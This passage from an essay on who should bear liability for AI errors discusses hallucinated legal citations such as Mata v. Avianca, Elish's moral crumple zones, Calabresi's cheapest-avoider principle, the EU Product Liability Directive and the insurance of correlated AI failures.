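Anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court vouches that they have made reasonable inquiries into the facts and the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a document that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such incidents, records that when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge punished the two lawyers and their firm more for persisting in the mistake than for making it. He fined them $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

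Under Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024, lawyers need not become experts in AI, but they must understand the limits of the tools they use and check the output as thoroughly as the task requires. That does not always mean reading everything. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may test it on a smaller subset by comparing those contracts with their summaries. If the summaries are accurate, she need not read the other contracts. As with an auditor's sample, finding no errors in the summaries of 60 randomly chosen contracts would suggest that fewer than about 5 per cent of all the summaries are wrong. That may be good enough for a first look at a company's leases, but not if one overlooked clause could cause the deal to fail.

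A citation is far easier to check than a contract summary. Checking that a case exists takes about two minutes, or 40 minutes for a brief with 20 citations. Checking that each case supports the argument takes longer, perhaps 20 minutes a case, or nearly seven hours in total. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists misrepresented cases as well as fabricated ones. But lawyers had to read the cases they cited long before AI existed, so these incidents are evidence of whether lawyers are diligent, and little evidence of the limits of what people can check.

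Even so, they keep happening. The database listed 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a legal technology company, reported that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. That is about five new cases a day since May, up from about three a day between July 2025 and March 2026. The count includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and many of those people had no lawyer. Nobody knows how many filings use AI without this problem, so the figures can't show whether lawyers are becoming more careless or just using AI more.

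Courts have grown less patient with AI errors in legal briefs. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. This is fair to their clients, who did nothing wrong, but a careless lawyer may face only a small fine and some loss of credibility.

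Lawyers who use a specialist legal tool still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article which found that tools that search a legal database before answering still produced false information at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Newer versions may well do better. *Handling Hallucinations* also mentions a state court rule that now requires anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule can work because one person can do the check before the deadline. The opposing side is also likely to look the cases up, so lawyers have good reason to expect that someone will notice if they haven't checked.

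### Elish's moral crumple zone

Holding people responsible for work is much harder to defend when they have no practical way to check it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can absorb the blame when a complex system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blame falls on the person nearest to the system, who may have had little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

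One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the controls had sent a signal to close it. The operators then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. They did make some, but the threat of harsher punishment would not have fixed the control panel, which had no light showing the valve's actual position.

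A more recent accident is harder to judge. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her. The safety driver, who was looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Investigators blamed both the driver's inattention and the company's poor safety management. Unlike the sub-postmasters, the driver could have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had asked her to keep watch for long, uneventful periods, which, as Bainbridge pointed out, people cannot do.

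The objection also applies to a reviewer who has time to check 40 items a day but receives 400. If her employer threatens to dismiss her for any error, she may read her 40 more carefully, but the other 360 remain unread. Romanchuk and Bondar add that no one can tell from an organisation's records whether an approval followed a careful reading or a glance. After a failure, the log will show her name and the time of approval, which looks like proof that someone checked the item.

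### Refusing to sign

Defenders of personal liability reply that people who must answer for a result will refuse work they can't check, take longer over it, or demand better tools. A licensed engineer can withhold her seal, and because the project can't go ahead without it, her employer has a reason to give her what she needs. If the reviewer of 400 items could likewise leave 360 of them unapproved without losing her job, liability would create a backlog, and her manager would have to hire more people or send her less work.

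American anaesthesia offers some evidence for this reply. In the early 1980s anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine, and many claims involved patients who had stopped getting enough oxygen before anyone noticed. Harvard's teaching hospitals drew up minimum standards for monitoring patients, and the national society of anaesthetists adopted similar ones in 1986. Finger-clip devices that measure oxygen in the blood soon became routine, and claims and premiums fell. Liability probably explains only part of the improvement, because anaesthesia was already becoming safer for other reasons, such as better drugs. But the threat of lawsuits did lead the profession to adopt an instrument for measuring what doctors had previously had to guess.

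Liability can also produce extra work without extra safety. Active-duty American soldiers cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used this difference to study the effects of liability. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of what doctors do to avoid being sued therefore seems to protect the doctor more than the patient. Similarly, a nervous reviewer might add warnings to every AI summary instead of checking it against the original.

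The reply succeeds where the person can do a useful check and can safely refuse to approve the work without one. Engineers and lawyers can usually do both. The sub-postmasters could do neither, because they could not inspect Horizon and could not run a branch without it.

### Professional, employer, maker or insurer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For AI, that person or company may be the professional who uses a tool, the employer who decides how to use it, or the company that made it. An insurer can also take on the cost for a premium.

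| Who pays | What they can do to prevent harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional** | Check the particular case and refuse to sign | Cannot repair the tool and may lack time |
| **Employer** | Set workloads, choose tools, pay for checking | May pass the blame to staff |
| **Maker** | Correct a fault for every user at once | Does not know how each customer uses the tool |
| **Insurer** | Set conditions and charge risky users more | May refuse cover or be unable to assess the risk |

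Suppose a design program used by 10,000 engineers contains a subtle fault. If each engineer would need 20 hours to find it, together they would spend 200,000 hours, while the program's maker might find it in 500, so the maker should bear that risk. But if the program is sound and an engineer enters the ground under a building as rock when it is clay, only someone who knows the site can catch the error, and it would make little sense to hold the maker responsible.

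Software makers have mostly avoided such liability by contract, and customers are used to terms that don't promise error-free software. But companies cannot contract out of the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products, including software, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove a defect, and the person shows that a defect is likely, the court presumes one. This is almost the reverse of Britain's presumption about computers, because it helps the side that can't see inside the system. However, the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses, so it would not have covered a false shortfall at a post office.

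The employer is usually the best party to hold liable when reviewers have too much to check. A manager, unlike a reviewer, can decide that the reviewer will receive 40 items instead of 400. The manager also decides whether to pay for checks, and has more reason to do so if the company is liable for all the damage. Holding the company liable can be simple, as in a small 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its website's chatbot had given him wrong advice about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and did not expect the passenger to have checked one page against another. Romanchuk and Bondar's proposal for software would work similarly inside a company, by making someone answer for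 a whole batch of changes, or for the system that produces them, instead of pretending that a person has judged each change.

In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, argues that professional liability rules suit AI badly because lawmakers designed them for human errors. An invented case may pass from one lawyer's brief into a firm's templates, then into other briefs and even a court's opinion. Punishing the first lawyer does nothing about the copies. Haber is right about that, but each later lawyer also has a duty to look the case up, which takes two minutes. His argument is stronger for errors that take days to find, such as a wrong figure in a medical summary, which a busy doctor may have no practical way to trace.

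Insurers could in principle inspect software before they agree to cover it, as Hartford did with boilers. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby wants courts to reverse the presumption about computers and wants developers to need professional accreditation. He expects insurers to step in if companies have to show that their systems are reliable. An insurer would charge more for a system with a poor record, so the company it insures would have a reason to improve the system even if no court was examining it.

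Correlated errors make AI harder to insure than boilers. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $100,000 through a mistake by an AI system. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the firms' mistakes are independent, the bill will almost always be between $7 million and $13 million, and the insurer can set a sensible premium. If all the firms use the same model and the same fault affects them all at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Boilers mostly failed separately, so Hartford's inspectors could examine them one at a time. An insurer that covered thousands of users of one AI model would have to examine the model itself, and would need its maker's permission.
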